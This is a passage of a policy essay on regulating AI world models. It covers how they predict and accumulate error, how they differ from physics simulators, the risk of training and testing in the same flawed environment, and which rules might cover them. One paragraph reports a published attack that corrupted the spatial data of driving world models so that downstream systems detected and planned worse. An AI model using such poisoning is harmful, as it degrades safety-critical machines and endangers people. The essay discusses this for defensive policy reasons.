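# Governing world models: how policymakers might regulate AI systems that simulate the physical world

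## What world models are and what they are used for

A world model is an AI system that learns how an environment behaves and predicts how it changes in response to actions. The environment can be a kitchen table, a motorway, a factory floor or an imaginary landscape. Some world models generate scenes that a person can walk through on a screen. Others simulate environments where robots and driverless cars can practise, or let a machine predict the effect of a movement before making it. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent build world models, as do younger companies such as World Labs, AMI Labs and Odyssey.

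The idea of a world model is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before taking them. From the 1960s, AI researchers gave programs such models, but only for narrow settings with explicit rules. By 2018, work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, had shown that a program could learn to act inside a simulation and so need less practice in the real world. General-purpose systems are very new. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented its successor in October 2026. World Labs opened its Marble system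 to everyone in November 2025 and released a broader one, Atlas, a year later, according to the dates in its *Research & Insights*.

The term "world model" now covers too many kinds of system to be useful by itself. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who co-founded World Labs, complains in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that people apply it to a video model that generates beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that makes up a playable game as it goes, and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) judges systems by what they can do, regardless of what their makers call them. That approach is safer, and it starts with the task the system performs.

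### The prediction task

Reinforcement-learning textbooks have for decades described how an agent interacts with the world as a loop. The agent, which can be a person, a robot or a piece of software, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is everything that is true of the world at that moment, including every object and its position, speed and material. The agent can't see the state directly, so it chooses its next action from an observation, such as a camera image.

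A world model stands in for the world in this loop. Write oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action at that step. The model is a learned function f that takes the observations so far and an action, and returns a prediction of the next observation (the hat marks a prediction):

ôₜ₊₁ = f(o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

In practice f often gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the program draws one of them. To look a second step ahead the model has no second real observation to work from, so it uses its own first prediction:

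ôₜ₊₂ = f(o₁, …, oₜ, ôₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

From there on, every output becomes an input.

Take a robot arm that pushes a cup across a table in short taps. The cup falls when its centre passes the edge, and the centre starts 115 mm away. Each tap really moves the cup 20 mm. The model learned from recordings of slightly rougher tables and predicts 19 mm. (These are made-up numbers, small enough to follow by hand.)

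| Taps | Real distance to the edge | Predicted distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 mm | 115 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 95 mm | 96 mm | 1 mm |
| 2 | 75 mm | 77 mm | 2 mm |
| 5 | 15 mm | 20 mm | 5 mm |
| 6 | cup has fallen | 1 mm | the predicted cup still stands |

A model that predicts a tapped cup's position to within one millimetre has made a good prediction. But each new prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors add up, and by the sixth tap the real cup is on the floor while the predicted one is still on the table. An existing error can also make later errors larger. If the predicted cup stands a little to the left of the real one, the next tap strikes it off-centre and it turns in a way the real cup never would. If each step enlarges the existing error by a fifth and adds another millimetre (eₙ₊₁ = 1.2eₙ + 1), the error is about 10 mm after six taps and 187 mm after twenty,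 compared with 20 mm after twenty taps if each step only added a millimetre.

Suppose a robot can predict where a tap will move a cup to within a millimetre. If it photographs the real cup after every tap and predicts only the next one, its predictions are never more than a millimetre out. A learned environment, meaning the simulated surroundings that a world model produces from data, gets no such correction when it runs on its own outputs, so its errors can build up. Much of the difficulty in regulating these systems comes from that difference.

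### Predicting pictures and predicting summaries

Developers build world models in two main ways. In the generative approach, the model predicts the next image. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second. The model computes each frame from the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's latest input. If the user returns to a spot after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it showed there before. In one example, the trees beside a temple stay in place as they pass in and out of view, although the model has no stored three-dimensional map of them. One minute of the scene takes 1,440 successive predictions, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that generating a scene this way is harder than generating a whole video at once because inaccuracies accumulate.

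Most generative world models need action-labelled data, that is, recordings that show both what happened and which action caused it. Genie 3 is an exception. Its training, Tran explains, ran on ordinary unlabelled video, from which the model inferred what kind of action must lie between one frame and the next. Nvidia's Cosmos also learns by predicting video, and it shows how short the step from pictures to machines can be. After further training, a variant named Cosmos Policy outputs motor commands for a robot. That makes it a controller, the learned program that chooses a machine's actions. (Engineers call such a program a "policy", which is an unhappy word in a discussion of regulation.)

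Generated scenes still stay consistent only for minutes, and the published figures are hard to compare. Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed "a few minutes" of consistency for Genie 3, with a visual memory of about one minute. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of its predecessor. However, Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists around a minute of continuous interaction. The doubling probably refers to memory and the one-minute figure to session length, but neither source defines its measure. There is less doubt about how scenes fail. Details and objects shift or drift, and this happens more in longer runs, after several complicated edits to the scene, or as the user moves around.

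The second way is to predict a compressed summary of the scene and never draw the picture at all. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning pioneer and co-founder of AMI Labs, argues that animals do not reconstruct their whole field of vision in order to anticipate what comes next, and that machines should not either. LeCun's method goes by the name JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. In training, V-JEPA (the version for video) hides blocks of a clip across several frames and has the model predict a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for what happened in the hidden part. The colour of a ball has no bearing on how it falls, so the model learns to drop it. In notation, an encoder E turns each observation into a vector, and a second function g predicts the next vector:

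zₜ = E(oₜ),  ẑₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

V-JEPA 2 learned first from a large body of video and then from just 62 hours of robot data. Tran reports that it could then plan how to handle objects that were not in its training data, in settings that were also new. The robot has a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a saucer, and the encoder turns both that picture and the current camera image into vectors. The program tests many possible sequences of movements in the model and keeps the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again, so the camera corrects the model's predictions at every step.

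Tran cites early benchmarks in which JEPA models matched generative ones with roughly 1.5 to 6 times less training data, though this advantage may not hold at larger scale. Generative models cost more to run, but Wayve, a self-driving company, found that its own improved predictably with more data and computing power. Generative models also produce output that an inspector can watch, whereas a reader cannot interpret a JEPA model's vectors until someone attaches them to a task. Nabla, a clinical AI company that has partnered with AMI Labs, argues instead that an explicit internal state leaves a clear audit trail and would make regulatory approval easier. Software can indeed log every vector, but a log of numbers does not explain what the system took the patient's condition to be. It is not yet clear which design will prevail, and Justin Johnson, another co-founder of World Labs, explains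 in TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026) why the field still has no established recipe.

### How they differ from language models and physics simulators

A language model runs a similar loop. It predicts the next fragment of text, adds it to what came before and predicts again. According to Zhang and colleagues, a world model differs in that it must reason counterfactually, predicting the consequences of actions, including actions that its training never covered. A language model can write a sensible sentence about a cup near the edge of a table without keeping any record of where the cup is. Products already combine the two kinds of model. Genie 4 uses Google's Gemini Omni to make scenes look realistic, and another Gemini model breaks complicated prompts into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps when the user intervenes.

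The contrast with conventional physics simulators matters more for regulators, because they have long experience with them. Engineers write the rules of a conventional simulator. For the cup, they would enter the speed v that a tap gives it, the friction coefficient μ of the table and the acceleration of gravity g, and the program would compute the sliding distance as v²/2μg. At just under 0.4 metres a second and a friction coefficient of 0.40, the cup slides 20 mm. If an engineer had typed 0.42, the program would give 19 mm, the same error the learned model makes. But an inspector could find that number in the file, measure the table and correct it. A learned model has no separate entry for friction. Whatever it has learned about friction is spread across the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so the only way to discover the error is to compare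 predictions with real cups.

The advantage of a learned model is that it makes new environments faster and easier to build. Factory and city simulations on platforms such as Nvidia's Omniverse are mature products, but specialists have to build each environment slowly and by hand. A learned model can produce one from a prompt or a few photographs. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Marble outputs collision meshes, surfaces that a conventional physics engine can compute with, so a learned model can supply the room while the engine's written rules govern what happens in it.

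### Renderers, simulators and planners

Li's essay classifies world models by their output, and the Stanford brief, which Li co-authored, uses the same categories. A renderer outputs observations, usually images or video for people to view. An architect can use one to see a new hospital wing before construction starts. Renderers are the most commercially mature of the three types, and the brief places Marble and Tencent's HY-World 2.0 among them. Developers optimise renderers to look plausible, so a convincing picture of the wing does not show how its structure or the crowds in it would behave.

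A simulator outputs the state of a scene, including its geometry and physics, in a form that other programs can compute on. It can be used, for example, to test how a robot behaves in a warehouse. Learned simulators are at an early stage, chiefly because data with explicit geometry and material properties is far scarcer than internet video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) illustrates the current state of the work. The company filmed two large spaces with a phone and gave Atlas 24 frames of each. Atlas reconstructed the spaces and then generated the colour and depth images that a robot's cameras would record along a chosen path. It invents whatever the input leaves out. Given one photograph of a garden, it generated an aerial view that showed the garden correctly but made up the surroundings. The whole scene matched the real place only after a third photograph was added. World Labs considers it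 an advantage that one model produces both the space and the robot's view of it. This is also a weakness for testing robots, because a mistake in the space will recur in the robot's view and nothing else in the simulation will reveal it.

A planner outputs actions. Given an observation and a goal, it decides what the machine should do next, such as how a rescue robot should move through a damaged building. The definition fits a little less well here, because Li counts vision-language-action models as planners. These models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a model may go straight from image to movement without predicting the movement's effects, in which case it fails the test of the prediction task, which V-JEPA 2 passes.

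Li also calls simulation the linchpin of the three because both pictures and actions can follow from it. World Labs sells simulation products, which is one reason to question the claim, and there are technical reasons too. The Stanford brief itself mentions recent models that learn appearance, dynamics and control together, and whose ability to plan emerges from learned visual dynamics without a simulator in between. The categories are also applied inconsistently. Li's essay presents Marble as a first move into simulation, while the brief lists it as a renderer. The categories work well for describing what a system is doing in a given use, but less well for classifying products.

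### From the laboratory to the production line

Planners had a poor reputation in the summer of 2026. Li wrote in June that almost all robot demonstrations took place in heavily constrained laboratory setups, with few objects and short tasks. Zhang and colleagues made the same judgement in July, except for some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots that work reliably within bounded domains. At the end of that month, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips. Parada described most existing robots as pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive sequences. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the company's own figures showed that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate work.

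By November, Google DeepMind had announced a more capable vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In the laboratory, the company evaluated the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. The company also ran a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its slot, with a success rate of 96 per cent. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved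 the arms and hands.

The statement that robots manage only narrow laboratory tasks is therefore out of date in one respect, because this narrow task was done in a real factory. It is harder to judge how widely the result applies, because the company did not disclose the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the speed of the line. A 96 per cent success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. Its practical meaning also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each attempt is a single bracket and failures are independent, the robot would complete a kit of ten brackets about two times in three.

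### Four roles

For a regulator, how a world model is used matters more than how it is designed, and one model can have several uses. It can be a product that people explore, as Genie 4 is in Google's Project Genie, where subscribers create worlds and move through them. If a cup vanishes from a table in one of these worlds, the error usually has no consequences beyond the user noticing it.

A world model can be used to train machines. Wayve generates synthetic driving scenes, including rare ones such as emergency braking and sudden cut-ins, because waiting for enough of them on real roads would be slow and dangerous. SurgWorld, a generative model for surgical robotics, produces controllable video of operations to make up for the shortage of real footage. An error in the world model passes into the controller trained on it. A robot that practised with the cup in the table above would learn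 that six taps are safe, and would act on that with a real cup.

World models can be used to test AI agents. Google DeepMind put SIMA 2, an agent trained on commercial video games, into Genie 3 worlds it had never encountered, and it could find its way, follow instructions and complete tasks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that in an earlier experiment of the same kind, Genie 3 had no information about the agent's goal and simply simulated the results of its actions. A fair test needs that separation, which a more recent robotics experiment with Genie 4 lacks. In that experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A model given a caption about an arm lifting a pipette will tend to show an arm lifting a pipette, whether or not a real arm could do it. This isn't a problem if the aim is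 to produce varied scenes, but it would be a serious one if somebody offered the video as evidence that the robot works.

Finally, a machine can use a world model to plan its actions, as when V-JEPA 2 guides a robot arm. Errors in the model then affect the world immediately, though the machine can use the next camera image to correct them if it takes images often enough and nothing irreversible has happened. People can also plan with world models. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical wildfire commander who tests evacuation routes in a continuously updated model of roads, hospitals and the power grid before giving an order. The commander has one disadvantage compared with the robot arm, because the first real evidence of a mistaken route may arrive only after people are already driving along it.

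## Whether world models need rules of their own

Governments have mostly written AI rules for language models and agents. The rules for language models cover content, such as whether a system's answers are accurate, lawful or harmful. Those for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, cover which actions a system may take and who has to approve them. In their July 2026 brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that world models call for a further check, on the simulated environment the model has learned.

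1. Content rules inspect what an AI system generates, and authority rules inspect what it may do.
2. People use learned environments in place of the physical world to train a machine, to test it or to guide a decision.
3. When a learned environment is wrong, every machine trained in it, every certificate that relies on it and every decision it informs inherits the error.
4. A learned environment can look flawless and still be wrong, so the error can spread without anyone noticing.
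5. Inspecting content and limiting authority will not reveal such an error.

Therefore somebody must also establish that the learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use.

The third premise is slightly overstated, since a world model that gets wet roads wrong does no harm to a warehouse robot that never encounters rain. But there is direct evidence that errors can pass from a world model to the systems trained on it. Tran describes an attack, published in February 2026, on world models that generate driving video. The researchers altered the spatial data the models work from, which let them add or remove vehicles and misalign lanes while the video still looked normal. Systems trained on the corrupted video became about 4 per cent worse at detecting objects in three dimensions and roughly 20 per cent worse at planning. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately,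 but accidental errors of the same kind could do the same damage.

The conclusion is only that a check is needed. It doesn't settle who should carry it out or whether any law needs to mention world models.

### A car that learns to drive too fast in the rain

The brief's main example is a self-driving car, which Amy Zegart, one of its authors, describes most fully in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026). The car trains in a simulated city and then takes its safety test in the same city. If the simulated roads are less slippery in the rain than real ones, the car learns to drive too fast in the wet but still scores well, because the test contains the same mistake.

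Zegart gives no numbers, but the formula for the sliding cup supplies them, since a braking car also stops after a distance of v²/2μg. Suppose the car can see 40 metres ahead in heavy rain and must always be able to stop within that distance. Training rewards it for driving as fast as this limit allows. The real wet road has a friction coefficient of 0.4, while the world model behaves as if it were 0.6. (The values are invented, and reaction time is left out.) The highest permissible speed is then

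v = √(2μg × 40 m)

which gives 78 km/h in the model and 64 km/h on the road. The table compares a controller that trained in the flawed model with one that trained in an accurate model.

| Where the controller trained | Speed it chooses | Stopping distance in the flawed model | Stopping distance on the real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 78 km/h | 40 m | 60 m |
| Accurate model | 64 km/h | 27 m | 40 m |

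If something blocks the real road 40 metres ahead, the first car hits it at about 45 km/h. But in the flawed model both cars pass the test, and the first looks better because it arrives sooner.

Running the test more often doesn't help, because even ten thousand simulated stops would give a very precise but wrong estimate of the stopping distance. A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the error. If the manufacturer required the car to stop with a tenth of the distance to spare, it would drive at 74 km/h and need 54 metres to stop. A few hard stops on a real wet track would expose the problem. A second simulator might too, if it hadn't been trained on the same recordings.

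Researchers already train and test controllers in the same learned environment. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Genie Envisioner, a platform that uses one video-generating system to train robot controllers, evaluate them and run the simulation. Google's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated its controllers inside a simulator built on Veo, the company's video generator. These are research uses, and a team that compares its own controllers this way is not yet asking a regulator to rely on the result.

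An engineer who typed 0.6 into a conventional simulator would produce the same dangerous car, but as with the cup, the engineer's mistake would be easier to find. A learned model also has a weakness that comes from the way it learns, which *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the action-coverage gap. A driving model usually learns from recordings of people driving. It estimates p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and an action a, and the estimate is reliable only for combinations of o and a that the recordings contain. People tend to slow down in the rain, so the recordings will contain plenty of wet roads but very few emergency stops on them from 78 km/h, which are the stops a safety test needs to assess.

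A regulator cannot infer how well a world model follows commanded actions from the quality of its images. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better images followed commanded actions less well. Two models are a small sample, but one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unreliable.

### What the proposals would do

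The Stanford brief proposes surprisingly little regulation for a document about governance. Its framework has three pillars. Under "infrastructure and incentives", the US government would pay for computing power, shared action-labelled data and public simulation environments, and the National Science Foundation would coordinate the work. Under "proportional safeguards", requirements would become stricter the closer a system comes to safety-critical simulation or physical action. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop evaluation methods, and outside evaluators would choose the test conditions and run the tests. Developers would delete sensor data they no longer need, and machines would keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, inferred and did. Under "public sector capacity", government agencies would use their purchasing power to obtain independent tests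 and the right to examine a vendor's simulation.

Two of these pillars are spending and purchasing. A company that ignored them would break no law, though it might lose a government contract. When Stanford HAI asked what policymakers should do first, Zegart named funding for measurement, then procurement, then public datasets. Until the measurements exist, the brief relies on existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

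Tran's primer, published the same month, takes a national security perspective and consists mostly of questions, including which existing rules apply and what they miss. NIST's guidance on generative AI covers data privacy, information security and the supply chain, but NIST wrote it mainly with language models in mind. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires tests under hostile conditions, but has no provision for checking whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy. Tran considers that check the most important one for world models. US regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear power each cover part of the subject.

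Tran also asks what regulators should do about systems whose faults may show up only in use. Possible answers include monitoring, recalls, liability, and separate software that monitors the machine and can intervene while it is running. She also asks whether institutions used to dealing with a few language-model companies can handle a field that includes robot makers and old industrial firms. Finally, she asks whether rival states treat world models as a priority, which China does.

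Policymakers could instead regulate embodied AI, meaning machines that sense and act in the physical world. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, takes this approach, and the preprint, *Embodied AI* (2025), sets out the proposals at length. National bodies would certify these systems before public use, based on safety evaluations and a "model card" describing how the system was trained and where it is meant to operate. Industry standards would require a black box that records sensor input before an accident. Legislators would decide who is liable for fully autonomous machines and prepare support for workers whom the machines replace. The paper discusses simulation only briefly and leaves simulation's effect on training to a separate review.

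Certification of this kind could still catch the skidding car, because an inspector who made it brake on a wet track would find the fault without looking at the world model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the simulated environment still needs inspection because a buyer has to know how a vehicle behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test those at scale. A track test can't show, for example, how the car responds to several thousand variations of a child running out from behind a lorry at dusk in the rain. Rules for machines are therefore enough as long as a manufacturer proves safety with real tests, but once simulated results are part of the evidence, somebody also has to check that the simulation is reliable.

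Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's idea into duties. The post updates a set of principles for AI oversight, five of which now refer to the learned environment:

- **Fidelity** requires validation of the environment for its intended use.
- **Safety** requires real-world validation before a simulation-trained system goes into service, and safe behaviour when the system meets conditions that the environment left out or got wrong.
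- **Metrics** requires measurements of physical validity, of transfer to real conditions and of performance at the limits of the environment's competence.
- **Accountability** requires a time-stamped record that also identifies the versions of the model and simulator and any human intervention.
- **Security** requires protection of the environment against poisoned data, manipulated sensors and tampering with the simulation.

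The duties begin once a system's conclusions move a machine, inform a safety decision or help justify a certificate that other people rely on. The deployer must establish validity beforehand. These are principles for contracts, procurement and audits. They have no legal force of their own and contain no thresholds. Placing the duty on the deployer is also awkward. As Zhang and colleagues note, the most useful simulator for a self-driving shuttle is often the vendor's own, because it depends on proprietary details, and the agency buying the shuttle may have no access to it. The duty works only if the contract or the law requires the vendor to provide that access.

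Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the brief by early December 2026. Those who wrote about the subject in the autumn still focused mostly on machines. The World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026) treats drones, vehicles and humanoid robots as a joint problem of security and safety. Neely's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World* (2026) calls for five practical rules for embodied AI. This focus suggests that the idea of inspecting the environment has not yet spread far beyond Stanford and the people who test simulators.

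### Who is making the argument

Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the brief, is chief executive of World Labs and on partial leave from Stanford. World Labs announced $1 billion in new funding in February 2026, according to the law firm Bristows. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both build world models and appear in the brief. The brief discloses Li's post and the institute's funding, and says that no outside body sets the institute's research agenda.

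Some of the recommendations fit these interests. Public money for computing power would tend to increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and a warning against rigid regulation suits every developer. World Labs, as a young company competing with Google, could gain from shared robot data. Other recommendations would burden the same firms, especially independent testing and inspection of proprietary simulators.

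Support from people with different interests makes it less likely that the brief's argument merely reflects bias. Tran, at a separate institute, identified the same gap in the Pentagon's testing rules, and Oefinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, reached a similar conclusion from work on simulator engineering. The law school's post adds no independent support, because its author took the idea from the brief.

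### Whether existing law is enough

Much existing law already applies if the skidding car injures somebody, and Perlo and colleagues survey the main rules. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, responsible while the car drives itself. German law holds the "keeper" of a highly automated vehicle strictly liable for injuries, so the victim would not have to show whether the fault was in the tyres, the controller or the world model. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires safety tests for many kinds of robot. Bristows suggests that where a company relies on simulation to claim that a product is safe, the legal questions will include whether it designed, validated and documented the simulation reasonably. On that view, existing law may cover the learned environment without a new statute.

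Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Perlo and colleagues concede that regulation may be unnecessary where the market rewards safety, but they expect competition to push companies to ship products quickly instead.

But liability and market pressure both work by making a company look harder for faults, and the company in the rain example had already tested its car, which passed. The first sign of trouble would be an accident. If several manufacturers had licensed the same world model, each might have sold cars with the same fault by then. Compensation law would handle the victims' claims one by one, but it would not make anyone responsible for testing the shared world model beforehand.

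Existing procedures may also be inadequate for a technical reason. Engineers use established methods to accredit simulators for safety-critical work, and vehicle regulators already inspect simulation tools. But according to Oefinger and colleagues, these methods rely on the simulator being built on physics, so that engineers can check it part by part, and none has yet been adapted to a generative world model. They overstate the difficulty when they call the gap between such a model and reality "immeasurable", since the highest level of their own five-level scheme requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results. They do show that the gap can be measured only where somebody has carried out real tests for comparison. Vehicle regulators already have inspectors and legal powers, but they need a revised procedure for generative world models.

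The position is worse for general-purpose robots. Cars mostly stay on roads, whereas a household robot may go anywhere in a home. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate such a robot's behaviour. It is also unclear which authority would be responsible. This is a serious gap, but it is in the law on robots generally, since it would also affect a household robot that had no world model.

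### Familiar problems under an unsettled name

Zhang and colleagues admit that many of the problems world models raise are "already familiar". Surveillance, the concentration of data in a few companies, the displacement of workers and military use are concerns with any AI that perceives or acts, whether or not it predicts its surroundings. Even the closed loop of training and testing is not unique to world models. Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other language models, and this can miss errors that both models are prone to.

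Perlo and colleagues faced a similar objection, that safe language models would make for safe robots. They replied that a physical setting magnifies the risks and adds new ones. A better reply for world models is that their predictions can be checked against physical measurements. A simulated stopping distance can be compared with one measured on a wet track, whereas people can keep disagreeing about whether an essay is good or a summary fair. A duty to show validity is therefore easier to define for a learned environment than for most of what language models produce. This is a reason to have the duty but not to confine it to world models, because it would make equal sense for any simulation, learned or programmed, that somebody offers as evidence of safety.

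Bristows warns that the terminology for world models has yet to settle, and Li's division into renderers, simulators and planners is not the only one. In *世界模型* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 reports a five-level scheme from Zhu Jun, founder of Shengshu Technology, which runs from generating a world to organising one. Some systems also lack the object that the brief proposes to inspect. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, points out that many world models built for control return only a movement or a score, without the report on the state of the scene that a traditional simulator gives, so an inspector can test little besides the movements.

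These difficulties are manageable if the rule applies to what people do with a system. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a similar earlier case. Policymakers had designed their rules around AI that makes predictions about people or events, and the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI did not fit the assumptions behind those rules. The paper nevertheless advises regulators to target uses and impacts, and to rely sparingly on technical features as a substitute. The Stanford authors agree. Russell Wald, another of them, told the institute's interviewer that "we can't regulate world models as a single category". So the leading advocates of special attention to world models do not want a world-model act. Legislators would still have to define the uses they want to regulate.

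### Whether it is too early

Zhang and colleagues also reject a rigid regulatory playbook as "premature and ill-conceived", and Stanford Law School takes the same view. The pace of change since July supports them. The brief used Genie 3 to illustrate the limits of frontier models, and Google DeepMind released Genie 4 three months later. In October, Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports, AMI Labs published a new version of its JEPA method that raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18 to 73 per cent. In July a team led by Zhang Lihua of Fudan University released Fysiverse, which uses a physics engine to work out what will happen and a generative model to draw the result. A rule written for systems that learn their physics from video might not cover Fysiverse, although the finished scene could look much the same to a user.

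The case for acting early rests on experience with language models. In The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*, Wald recalls warning Congress about language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, to no effect, and says many lawmakers now do not know what a world model is. Zegart argues that proprietary systems will be much harder to change once they are part of infrastructure, commercial fleets and military operations. Disclosed funding for physical AI reached $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to CB Insights figures cited by 科技日报. But investment is a poor measure of use in safety-critical work, and *From Generation to Simulation* concludes that world models still fall markedly short of rigorous simulators, partly because their output is hard to verify.

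The lack of good tests is a stronger reason for caution than the pace of change. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to approve a world model for safety-critical use. If a regulator required proof of validity now, honest developers might have nothing suitable to submit, while others could submit image-quality scores. A requirement that nobody knows how to meet can do harm by producing certificates that people then trust.

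Regulators can field-test simulators using existing measurement methods. For example, a regulator can require a manufacturer to brake a real car on a wet road, record the stopping distance and compare it with the simulator's prediction. If the simulator predicts 40 metres and the car needs 60, the regulator should not approve the car or anything else whose evidence depends on how that simulator models wet roads.

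## Choosing which systems a rule covers

A regulator who wants manufacturers to run such braking tests must first decide which manufacturers have to run them. Lawyers call the fact that brings a legal duty into force its trigger. For world models the main candidates are the model's architecture, its size or its developer's, its function, and its intended use. They are easier to compare as draft rules:

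- An architecture rule covers any learned model that predicts the next observation, or a summary of it, from an action.
- A size rule covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by a company with annual revenue above $500 million.
- A functional rule covers simulators and planners but exempts renderers, which only show a scene.
- A use rule covers any system whose conclusions move machinery, inform a safety decision or support a certificate that other people rely on.

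The size rule uses California's figures, and the use rule follows the test in Stanford Law School's principles. Four invented systems illustrate how the rules apply. A technology giant sells a game-world generator trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A start-up has built a small generative driving simulator whose results a carmaker wants to submit to a vehicle authority. A mid-sized robot maker sells a warehouse robot whose planner turns camera images directly into movements. A consultancy has built a city model for evacuation planning from a learned traffic model, a conventional fire simulator and a large language model bought from another technology giant.

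| System | Architecture rule | Size rule | Functional rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-world generator | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Driving simulator for certification | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Planner in a warehouse robot | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| City model for evacuation plans | Traffic model only | Language model only | Covered | Covered |

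If the aim is to check that a learned environment is valid, a good rule would cover the last three systems and exclude the game. The size rule does nearly the opposite. The functional rule and the use rule both classify all four systems correctly, so the choice between them depends on how well each works when companies change their products or customers find new uses for them.

### Architecture

An engineer with access to the model can check whether an architecture rule applies to it. But legislators would have to define the architecture, and Bristows points out that systems sold as world models do not all share one. The draft rule above avoids the label by describing the prediction task. It still does not cover the warehouse robot, because the robot's planner never predicts the effects of its movements.

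It would also miss a language model that controls a robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models' control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, fitting a part onto a cart and watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at a conveyor task that is close to light factory work.

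Every model failed at other tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and none got all the laundry into the washing machine. The robot was also simulated, so it could not hurt anyone. However, language models have made similar progress on real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which GPT-6.2 Astra operated two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 41.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for its predecessor two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in the company's index of robot controllers, ahead of every architecture designed to control robots.

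A robot arm can injure a warehouse worker whether the program controlling it predicts images or text. A language model able to steer a humanoid may well have learned something about how objects move, and so contain a kind of world model. But if legislators drafted a rule on that basis, it would cover every large language model, including those that only answer email.

A model's capabilities also depend on the system it is part of. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A regulator who classified the language model and the controller separately would learn little about what they can do together.

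A system's architecture still helps regulators choose how to test it. Zhang and colleagues note that video generators tend to have trouble keeping a scene consistent, while systems built on explicit geometry keep the scene stable but may get its changes wrong. An inspector should therefore check each type for different faults.

### Training compute and revenue

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before release and an official can check it. The usual approximation for training compute is

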